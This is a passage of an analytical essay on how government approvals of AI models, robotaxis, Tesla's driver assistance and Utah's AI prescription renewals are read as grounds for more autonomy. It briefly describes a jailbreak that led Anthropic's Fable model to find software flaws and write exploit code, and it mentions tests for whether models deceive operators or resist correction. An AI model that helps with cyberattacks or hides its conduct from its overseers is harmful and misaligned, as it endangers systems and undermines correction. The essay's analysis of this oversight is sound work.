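Another part of the order could look like an endorsement. It directed officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A hospital manager who gets a model through a government programme might reasonably infer that officials think it useful for defending the hospital's computers. The official decision would provide almost no support for then letting the model schedule operations without supervision because "the government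 gave it to us".

People who want to know what the government checks can't easily find out. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September and when Conner wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on 13 October.

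People could have avoided the mistakes about drugs and certificates by reading the published rules, but here even someone who spent a week on the question would have to guess the justification for a decision.

### Two models withdrawn and restored

The government soon showed that it could take a model off the market. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

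The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time.

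On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

Anthropic said in its announcement that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers tested whether people could trick the model into helping them with cyberattacks. Readers got the testers' opinion from the company that made the model.

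Some details changed as others retold the story. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the classifier would block the method "99.9%" of the time, or all but one attempt in a thousand. Anthropic had said "over 99%", which allows for almost one attempt in a hundred getting through.

A more important confusion concerns the word "alignment". In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his office had helped to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and that the aim was "alignment across the US Government". Lutnick probably meant that government agencies now agreed. But Bove reported that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

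In AI research, a system is aligned if it pursues the goals people intend. Someone who knows that meaning could take Lutnick's post, or Bove's account of it, to mean that the government had checked whether Fable could be trusted to act as intended. Passing such a check would be a good reason to give Fable more autonomy, but a test of whether users can jailbreak a model doesn't show whether the model can be trusted in that way.

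### The disputed green light

When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied, and CAISI ran further tests.

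In early July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official said all testing was voluntary and companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

Some later accounts left out the official's denial, much as people left out "falsely" when they quoted Justice Holmes on shouting fire in a theatre. Quartz (2026), citing Axios, wrote that the administration had "approved a broad rollout". OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*.

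However, the people who wrote "approved" may have understood the situation better than the official's statement suggests. Less than two weeks after the government forced a competitor to withdraw two models, OpenAI held back its own model at the government's request. It launched the model widely after talks with the government. A company in that position might well treat the end of the talks as permission, even if the White House described it differently.

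Officials had also encouraged comparisons with formal approval. Particle.news' *White House Tempers Talk of Mandatory AI Model Vetting* reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett likened possible AI reviews to the FDA's drug testing while the administration was still considering what to do. Senior aides soon signalled that the administration wasn't committed to a blanket approval system.

A secret measure of hacking ability is a much narrower check than the FDA's, and people who accept Hassett's comparison might also carry over an exaggerated idea of what FDA approval means.

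These statements show how officials, companies and reporters describe government testing, not what their audiences believe. The British survey on who should certify AI doesn't settle this either, because respondents were asked whom they wanted as a certifier, not how much certification would reassure them.

The statements also describe clearance to release a model, not to let it work with less supervision. But a company that releases a general-purpose model usually releases its autonomous features too, so people may not separate the two kinds of clearance. Someone who thinks the government cleared GPT-5.6 might assume the clearance covered everything the product does.

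### Licensing in practice

Some analysts, including Conner in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, think the American arrangement is in effect a licensing system. Conner accepts that no single step created one, but argues that the steps together did. Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. OpenAI then limited its own release at the government's request. In Conner's view, a programme is voluntary "in name only" if companies have seen what happens to those that don't cooperate.

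The think tank Conner writes for is a long-standing critic of Trump, but people elsewhere on the political spectrum reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) says the order established an involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime" and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president's power. He warns that without public rules, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other's. He wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

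If these analysts are right, the public now infers more from a model's release than it used to. When the government had never stopped a release, its silence about a new model meant very little. Now that people have seen it stop even one, they may assume that any model still on sale has passed an inspection.

That assumption is justified only to the extent that the government stops the right models. In Anthropic's tests, older models that the controls didn't cover could reproduce the behaviour that had caused alarm, which suggests that the government may not have stopped the right ones in June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Politics may also have played a part in the government's decision. Bove notes that the Defense Department had earlier designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous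 warfare.

Suppose that, for reasons like these, the government lets through 70% of acceptable models and 60% of unacceptable ones. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so if you thought a model had a 50% chance of being acceptable, its release should raise that to 54%. The government would block more than a third of models and might look very strict, but it would tell the public almost nothing about which ones are acceptable.

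This calculation covers only the government's decision to allow or block a model, but testers can also help developers improve it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the company made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 during its discussions with officials. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable. If such changes fix real problems, people have a reason to trust a tested model more, even if the government would have allowed its release anyway.

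The size of that benefit is hard to judge, because Altman didn't say what the changes were. The known change to Fable made one kind of cyber misuse harder, but also made Fable block harmless coding requests more often. That change gives people some reason to worry less about hackers using Fable, but hardly any to leave it unsupervised.

### Who the testers answer to

There is a strong case for outside testing. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. The AI Security Institute argues that independent testers support public confidence by removing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Government testers can also use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't have. People therefore have good reason to trust a tested model more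 than an untested one, provided that the testers are independent and competent.

The American testers' independence is now in doubt. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross.

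Kratsios and Cairncross run the two White House offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If the report is right, the testers will answer to people who negotiate with the companies. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. The centre could gain both and still come under pressure to reach convenient conclusions.

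The centre needs more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired and lost a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

ABC News contrasts this with car safety. American government researchers crash cars with dummies inside into walls and publish the results, so anyone comparing two cars can see what the testers measured. Without a published report, someone who hears that CAISI tested an AI model can't see what was measured and is more likely to rely on assumptions.

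The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It argues that people shouldn't have to accept such judgements on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

The federation suggests that existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This extra assessment would take time. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners.

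These changes would make the NSA's judgements better evidence about a model's cyber capabilities. They could also make the public more likely to read too much into those judgements. In the earlier experiment on AI seals, a seal raised trust only among people who trusted the institution that issued it. If reform gives people good reasons to trust the testers, more of them may rely on a test to answer questions it didn't cover, unless the testers also explain its limits.

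### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies promised oversight including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding.

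*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for setting control standards and for board reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX, rather than xAI, among the signatories.

In the accord, the companies make promises about how they will run themselves, but the government doesn't officially approve any model. The companies will hire the auditors, who might confirm that a company follows its own procedures without judging whether a particular model is safe for a particular job. The TÜV certificate in the robo-adviser experiment had the same limit. ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

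But the accord could easily look like approval. It has "White House" in its name, the president announced it, and his task force sets the deadlines. At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. If a company later advertises that it has passed "the audit required by the White House accord", many people will probably think the government examined its products.

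Audits could still give people better grounds for confidence than they have now, especially if the auditors publish their findings. But the companies are due to have auditors before they have control standards, so anyone who treats the hiring of an auditor in December as a sign of safety will be relying on a check that has barely begun.

### What the tests leave out

Someone deciding whether to let an AI system work without human review needs to know how often it makes mistakes in that job, whether anyone would notice them, and whether they could be corrected, but government tests mostly address other questions.

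| What the testers ask | Who asks it | How a reassuring answer bears on removing the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model unusually good at cyberattacks? | NSA | It could do less damage of one kind if it went wrong |
| Can people get round its safeguards? | CAISSI, AI Security Institute | Outsiders would find it harder to misuse, but it could still make honest mistakes |
| Can it complete long tasks alone? | AI Security Institute | Testers are reassured by a low score, which makes it a poor candidate for working alone |
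| Could it deceive its operators or resist correction? | UK government, as a priority for the institute | People would have a better chance of noticing and stopping bad behaviour |

The tests are partly relevant to autonomy. An assistant that can't hack is somewhat safer to leave running overnight than one that can. Tests for deception are more relevant, since people can safely reduce their supervision only if the system doesn't hide its mistakes. But as with all tests for dangerous abilities, testers who get a clean result may have missed something that appears later.

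None of these tests measures how well a system does a particular office's work. A national institute couldn't realistically check every use of a general-purpose model, so whoever deploys the model has to check their own use of it. As with the two scooter regulators, neither of which tested the brakes, the danger is that a benefits office skips its own checks because it thinks the government has done them, while the government's testers assume that each office will check its own system.

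GPT-5.6 shows how different the question of a model's cybersecurity risks can be from the question of how autonomously it can act. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the government asked OpenAI to delay the wide release because of possible cybersecurity risks. OpenAI released the most powerful version, Sol, to the public with an "ultra" mode that can work harder on a task and delegate parts of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had evaluated Sol's ability to act autonomously, but *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the evaluation as inconclusive.

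A business deciding whether to let ultra mode run a project unsupervised could have read both that the government had given GPT-5.6 a green light and that METR had reached no firm conclusion about its autonomy. METR's evaluation is more relevant to that decision, and it gives no grounds for removing supervision. But "green light" is easier to remember than "inconclusive", and it is associated with the government.

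## Permits for autonomous systems and government use of AI

Agencies that license driverless cars have to decide how much a machine may do without a person, which government tests of AI models mostly don't cover. The agencies' records show what each approval covered, who later cited it, and what reasons officials gave for allowing more. Similar records exist for an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah and for the US government's own use of commercial AI.

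### Driverless taxis in California

A company needs permission from two agencies to run a driverless taxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the company's cars can use public roads, and where. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they can carry paying passengers. Both agencies grant permission in stages. The DMV has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the service to the public. The CPUC let companies carry passengers for free before it let them charge, and it has different rules for paid rides with and without a safety driver.

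Autonomy increases most when the safety driver is removed. In August 2023, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, won approval for paid rides without a safety driver. Later approvals let its already driverless cars operate in more places, and the latest also added a new vehicle. The date comes from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

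| CPUC approval | What it covered | Who decided | Days since application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2023 | San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | Commissioners | 241 |
| 1 March 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Staff, later affirmed by the commissioners | 42 |
| 19 May 2025 | More of the Bay Area, including San José | Staff | 54 |
| 14 August 2026 | Further parts of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai vehicle | Staff | 198 |

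The waits for approval did not keep getting shorter, as they should have if officials had simply grown more comfortable with each approval. They fell sharply when staff took over from the commissioners, but the latest was twice as long as the previous two combined. During that wait, staff asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders when the service breaks down.

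Staff can approve a change themselves if it falls within what the commissioners have already authorised. They check whether the company's passenger safety plan meets the requirements and rely on the DMV to judge whether the cars are safe on the road. They don't reconsider whether driverless taxis are a good idea.

This limited what opponents could argue in 2026. San Diego's public transport agency warned that stalled Waymos could block streets and tram tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco the previous December. The agency also wanted local governments to have a say, and its taxi committee feared for drivers' jobs. Waymo argued that both protests were attempts to reopen the decision that had set up the permit system, and CPUC staff rejected them for that reason.

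The earlier decision made the later one easier without needing to change anyone's mind. Even if the San Diego agency disliked driverless taxis as much as ever, its objections wouldn't count in that proceeding. This is closer to Volokh's cost-lowering slope than to the attitude-altering one, since Waymo no longer had to win the general argument each time it expanded. Opponents could still raise that argument when the commission next revised its rules. They may also have had some influence, because staff later asked Waymo about breakdowns in service, among other things.

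The CPUC received 29 letters supporting Waymo's expansion, from groups including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California. Most emphasised benefits such as fewer crashes and easier travel for disabled people. Supporters didn't generally argue that the state had already approved Waymo's cars elsewhere. After the approval, Waymo spoke of bringing other communities the benefits "millions of Californians already enjoy", according to Fox Business' *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

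Officials also had much more evidence by then. The Mercury News (2026) puts Waymo's total at more than 220 million fully autonomous miles, and eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reports that the company reached 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026. Mileage alone doesn't show that the cars are safe, but more miles let regulators estimate crash rates more accurately. A regulator who had never heard of the 2023 approval might well have allowed the 2026 expansion on that evidence.

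### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, received the same permission as Waymo on the same day in August 2023. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a safety driver. It said the cars weren't safe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

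The DMV let Cruise deploy driverless cars in September 2021 after judging that they posed no unreasonable risk. About two years later it reversed that judgement and suspended Cruise. The CPUC still approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in March 2024, so officials evidently didn't treat the suspension as a judgement on driverless cars in general. A member of the public who remembered only that "California approved robotaxis" would have had no reason to distinguish the two companies.

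In April 2026, the California DMV opened the state's roads to larger autonomous vehicles for freight and public transport. The same rules strengthened its oversight and enforcement (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Experience with cars may have made officials more willing to consider trucks. Competition could also explain the change, since the company Aurora had begun driverless freight runs in Texas the year before.

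California's record mostly looks like a staged process working as intended. Officials removed the safety driver in steps, withdrew one company's permission after an accident and let another expand as its track record grew. The record doesn't show whether earlier permits changed what officials or the public believed.

### Opinion before and after the permits

The American Automobile Association regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 55% in early 2022 to 68% in early 2023, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The fall came after the CPUC's August 2023 approvals, but it was small, and most respondents lived in places the approvals didn't affect. In 2026, eWeek still described most Americans as unwilling to take a driverless ride.

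Opinion moved much further in San Francisco, where people could use the cars. In September 2023, a month after the approvals, the local political group GrowSF found that opponents of driverless taxis outnumbered supporters by about seven percentage points, so residents evidently hadn't been won over by the state's permission at that point. By July 2025 supporters led by about 38 points. This larger shift came while residents were riding in Waymos or encountering them on the street.

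That makes experience a better explanation than approval, though the polls don't prove it. Cruise had left by 2025, so people polled about driverless taxis were probably thinking of a different company with a better record. Some opponents may also have stopped caring once the cars became familiar, which would be closer to existence bias than to learning.

Evidence from Lithuania is less informative. After a 2024 trial of an autonomous bus in Vilnius, 80% of those surveyed said they would use such transport, according to LRT's *Lithuania raced to embrace self-driving car* (2026). The bus had completed at least 90% of its route in fully autonomous mode. Without a survey from before the trial, nobody can tell whether the bus changed people's minds or most of them already liked the idea.

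California's latest approval created a good opportunity to study the effect of permission separately from the effect of experience. Before the DMV's expansion in November 2025, Waymo's permitted area in Southern California lay mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Since August 2026 Waymo has had full permission to carry paying passengers in many more places, but it gave no timetable for starting service there. Researchers could survey people in those places before and after the approval, while they still had no local service. Any change in attitudes could then reflect the permission, or news about it, but not rides in their own town.

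The survey would also need a question about step B, such as whether the state should allow driverless school buses. People in San Francisco may have become happier with the driverless taxis they see every day without becoming more willing to put their children on a driverless bus.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

Tesla's case tests whether one country's limited approval becomes an argument for approval elsewhere. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a system that Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It can steer, brake and change lanes while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Drivers must watch the road and be ready to take over at once, and sensors check that they are paying attention.

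RDW wrote that a car with the system "is not self-driving", that the driver remains responsible and that the approval applied only in the Netherlands. It also warned that the American version of the software isn't comparable with the European one. Other EU countries could recognise the approval for their own roads, and RDW could ask for a vote on allowing the system across the EU.

RDW said that approving an advanced driver-assistance system was "not new", because BMW and Ford already had permission for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. But EU rules had limited hands-off driving to motorways, and Tesla's system could also drive through cities, among cyclists and pedestrians. RDW was presenting a bigger step as similar to earlier ones, which is the kind of comparison an attitude-altering slope depends on. However, RDW also spent more than 18 months examining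 Tesla's system, so the earlier approvals are very unlikely to have been its main reason for approving it.

Some people read the Dutch decision more broadly than RDW had intended. Lithuania soon recognised it, and EVMagz reported that a Lithuanian official, Taminskas, called the country one of the first in Europe "where cars can drive autonomously". But Juras Žymančius, a lawyer interviewed by LRT, pointed out that the system is only at level two on the industry's scale from zero to five, which means the driver must supervise constantly. In September, Popa (2026) wrote in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Europe had "already approved" the system, though the EU hadn't voted and only individual countries had allowed it.

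Tesla used the approval to seek others. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reports that four days after RDW announced the approval, a Tesla manager was lobbying Swedish officials to follow, before regulators had reviewed any documents. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told analysts that he expected approval in many more countries and that Tesla would then seek permission for driverless taxis in Europe. Driverless taxis would be a step B with much more autonomy. RDW's approval is weak evidence for that step, because RDW approved a system that a driver supervises.

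Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, who runs type approvals at RDW, also argued that a system "good enough for the Netherlands" should suit other countries (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*). Dutch streets are a hard test of how a car behaves around bicycles. But Nordic regulators were worried about mountain bends, which are rare in the Netherlands, and moose, which don't live there.

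### How other countries responded

Some governments relied on RDW's work, while others did their own.

| Country | Response in 2026 | Basis or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Recognised the approval in May | The Dutch certification, without its own tests |
| Estonia | Announced recognition by 1 June | The Dutch certification |
| Finland | Recognised it on 10 November | Its own assessment, after Tesla changed the name and speed controls |
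| France | Refused in July, backed EU approval in December | Had objected to speeding and weak driver monitoring |
| Sweden | Reported to be ready to oppose it | Wanted Tesla to remove the speeding function |

The Next Web's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving software just landed in its second European country* reported that Lithuania adopted the Dutch certification of the software instead of running a testing programme. By late November, twelve of the EU's 27 countries had approved the system, Faisal (2026) reported in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*. Copied approvals add little evidence, and Lithuania's added almost none, so the twelve approvals should not be counted as twelve separate checks.

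Finland shows that the process isn't all copying. In June its transport agency, Traficom (2026), explained why it hadn't yet decided. Drivers with their hands off the wheel need an extra moment to take over, and the wheel may be turning as they reach for it. The system could overtake on winding two-way roads. Drivers could also set it to go up to 50% above the detected speed limit, or 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road.

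Tesla later asked RDW to approve a lower margin of 10%, and RDW agreed in November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The system was also renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, which should reduce the risk that people think the approval covers driverless cars. Finland recognised the approval a week later. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) adds that the margin now resets to zero whenever the car restarts. Here, resistance from other regulators made step A narrower before it spread, the opposite of what a simple slippery slope would predict.

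France's change of position is harder to explain. Its transport minister said in July that the country wouldn't approve the system in its existing form. In December, Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that France would vote in favour. The lower speed margin addressed part of its objection, but other governments' approvals, more driving data or a wish not to be left behind could also have contributed.

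The EU committee may vote on Tesla's driver-assistance system on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries that have already approved the system have 28.7%. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister backed approval in October. If Germany and France joined the twelve in voting yes, the total would be 14 countries with about 62% of the population, just short of both thresholds. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed the system needs further safety changes before it can receive EU-wide approval.

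Traficom explains that after a yes vote, the Commission would have to adapt the general rules to the new technology, which would take about two years, and that every manufacturer could then use the technology. Tesla's exemption would thus become the ordinary standard. This could happen even if Europeans' attitudes to hands-off driving did not change, because the law requires the adaptation. ETSC, a group that campaigns for road safety, had warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) of hands-off driving across Europe on the basis of one national approval.

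### Evidence the public can't see

RDW's approval deserves more weight than a formality would. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours and checked Tesla's data. But RDW hasn't published the results. "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," van Nieuwenhoven told Reuters. In August, Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reported that Tesla had been pressing RDW for confidentiality since late 2024, though RDW says it decides for itself what to withhold.

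In April, RDW called Tesla's system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, it was saying only "at least as safe", and the public can't tell why the claim changed. The weaker claim is enough for the exemption, which requires only an equivalent level of safety, but people would be wrong to take the approval as proof that Tesla's system was the safest available.

RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It didn't explain what counts as relevant. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths for every billion kilometres that vehicles travel, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would lead to about 0.1 deaths. You would therefore expect no deaths even if the system were several times as dangerous as an average driver. The record is better evidence about minor crashes, which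 happen far more often, if RDW counts them as relevant.

Tesla had strong commercial reasons to push for approval, regardless of what anyone believed. Its European sales fell 27% in 2025, and it charges a monthly fee for the system. Musk also encouraged owners to lobby regulators. In this case, governments relied on one another, and a few people described a supervised system as autonomous. This doesn't show that the Dutch approval made Europeans more willing to accept driverless Teslas, and no EU country has used the approval as a reason to allow them.

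### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah's Department of Commerce announced that an AI system made by the company Doctronic could renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state allowed this under a programme that relaxes particular rules for companies testing AI, in return for supervision and data. Doctronic's system can renew about 190 common medicines that a doctor has already prescribed. It can't start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs such as opioids.

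In Utah, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they go out. The AI then handles that class itself, with some later checks. This resembles the hypothetical benefits office, where a clerk first signs every letter and the assistant later sends its own. But Utah specified both stages at the start, and when the doctors' review ends, officials can judge whether the AI is ready from 250 decisions rather than from their earlier approval.

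Those decisions are more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. Doctors would very probably notice a system that went wrong one time in 20. But if the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of every 250, there would be about a 37% chance that the first 250 contained none, and the first mistake could easily appear only after doctors had stopped checking each renewal in advance.

Doctronic supported its case by comparing its AI with human doctors. Politico reported that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But diagnosing a sore throat is a different job from checking whether a patient should stay on blood-pressure tablets, so the evidence didn't fully support the permission even before anyone proposed extending the programme.

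A few months later, Utah let a second company, Legion Health, test an AI system that renews a short list of psychiatric medicines for stable patients. Officials may have found the second agreement easier because they had already worked out the terms of the first, which would again be a cost-lowering slope. They may also have become more comfortable with the idea, but announcements of this kind don't show whether officials changed their minds or just saved a few weeks of drafting by reusing a template.

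In January 2025, before Utah acted, Representative David Schweikert introduced a much broader bill in Congress. It would let AI systems qualify as practitioners who can prescribe drugs, if a state authorised them and the FDA had approved them. The Utah programme can't have inspired that bill. If Congress passed it now, someone looking only at the order of enactment would see a state approve renewals and then the country approve prescriptions, even though the second step was proposed first.

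Cost and access are enough to explain Utah's interest in AI prescribing. Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal, and patients in rural areas can struggle to see a doctor before their tablets run out. Utah's programme is designed as a staged process, but it provides no evidence about public beliefs because nobody appears to have surveyed Utahns on AI prescribing before and after it began.

### The American government as a customer

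When the government buys an AI system, other buyers may reason that a system trusted by soldiers and tax officials must be good enough for them, even though the purchase doesn't give anyone else permission to use it.

Federal agencies' use of AI grew quickly in 2025. The Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, then added several companies' models to its list of approved products. OpenAI offered each agency a year of ChatGPT for $1, and Anthropic made a similar offer. In December the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave military and civilian staff access to Google's Gemini for work such as research and drafting documents.

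A $1 price makes the purchase a poor signal of quality. An agency loses very little by trying mediocre software at that price, so it has less reason to check that the software works than if it had paid full price. The low price can also help the companies win later contracts. By the time the offer expires, staff will have learned the product and built it into their routines, so keeping it will be easier than switching, and wider use could follow from that convenience alone.

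A government contract can be weak evidence that an AI model behaves well. xAI announced its contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, less than a week after its chatbot, Grok, had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The department may have had good reasons to want several suppliers, but it would have been a serious mistake to take the contract as a sign that officials had examined Grok and found its behaviour sound.

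AI companies use government adoption as a credential, though they often claim less than proof of safety. When Anthropic announced its $1 offer, it said the government version of its model, Claude, could handle work at the "High" level of FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services. Such an assessment gives a hospital a good reason to think the service protects stored data. It doesn't cover whether Claude gives correct answers or can safely act without someone checking. A careless reader could conclude that Claude is safe because it is secure enough for the government, much as customers in the WebTrust study concluded that a website's products were good because the site was secure.

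In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use AI companies' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose models were already running on classified networks, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. His argument counts against treating the military's existing use of a model as evidence that wider use is acceptable. Because of the refusal, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

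Anthropic treated its models' years of sensitive government work and their use in weapons as separate questions. The department argued mainly that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. Neither side's main argument was that Claude was safe in weapons because it had proved safe in offices. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement for classified work and said it had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

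Neither a staged process nor a change in beliefs explains federal adoption of AI very well. No regulator set out stages in advance and required evidence at each one. Agencies bought more because models had improved, prices were low and the government wanted to stay ahead of China. Adoption figures can't show whether government use made the public more willing to accept autonomous AI.

### Why the second link stays out of reach

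The second link is a claim about belief, but permits and contracts record decisions. Even the reasons officials give may not reflect what they think, because the law often determines which reasons they can give. CPUC staff had to decide whether Waymo's plan met the requirements. If they had also become more relaxed about driverless cars since 2023, their letter would probably have looked the same.

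When a wider permit follows a narrow one, that is only weak evidence that the first approval changed people's attitudes, because other explanations predict the same order. Suppose a wider permit would follow in 80% of cases where the first approval had changed attitudes, and in 70% of cases where it hadn't but the technology had performed well. The likelihood ratio would be only 80/70, or about 1.14, so someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would become 53% confident that attitudes had changed.

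Adding more cases doesn't help much if the selection is biased. People who look for slippery slopes tend to find systems whose permissions grew, and are less likely to notice a pilot that ended quietly or a company that never applied for the next permit. Cruise is easy to find because its failure was dramatic, but many smaller failures leave little record.

Approvals and public attitudes can also have a common cause. A regulator could expand a robotaxi service because of good crash data, and residents could welcome it for the same reason, without either influencing the other. As with the marriage laws, a country that recognised the Dutch approval early may already have had an enthusiastic public.

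Records can still provide evidence against a particular account. If officials had cited the Dutch approval as their reason for allowing driverless Teslas, that would have been direct evidence that those officials, at least, thought it covered more than it did. So far, the clearest examples of someone reading too much into the approval are a Lithuanian official's remark and a journalist's summary, and neither shows how many people believed it.
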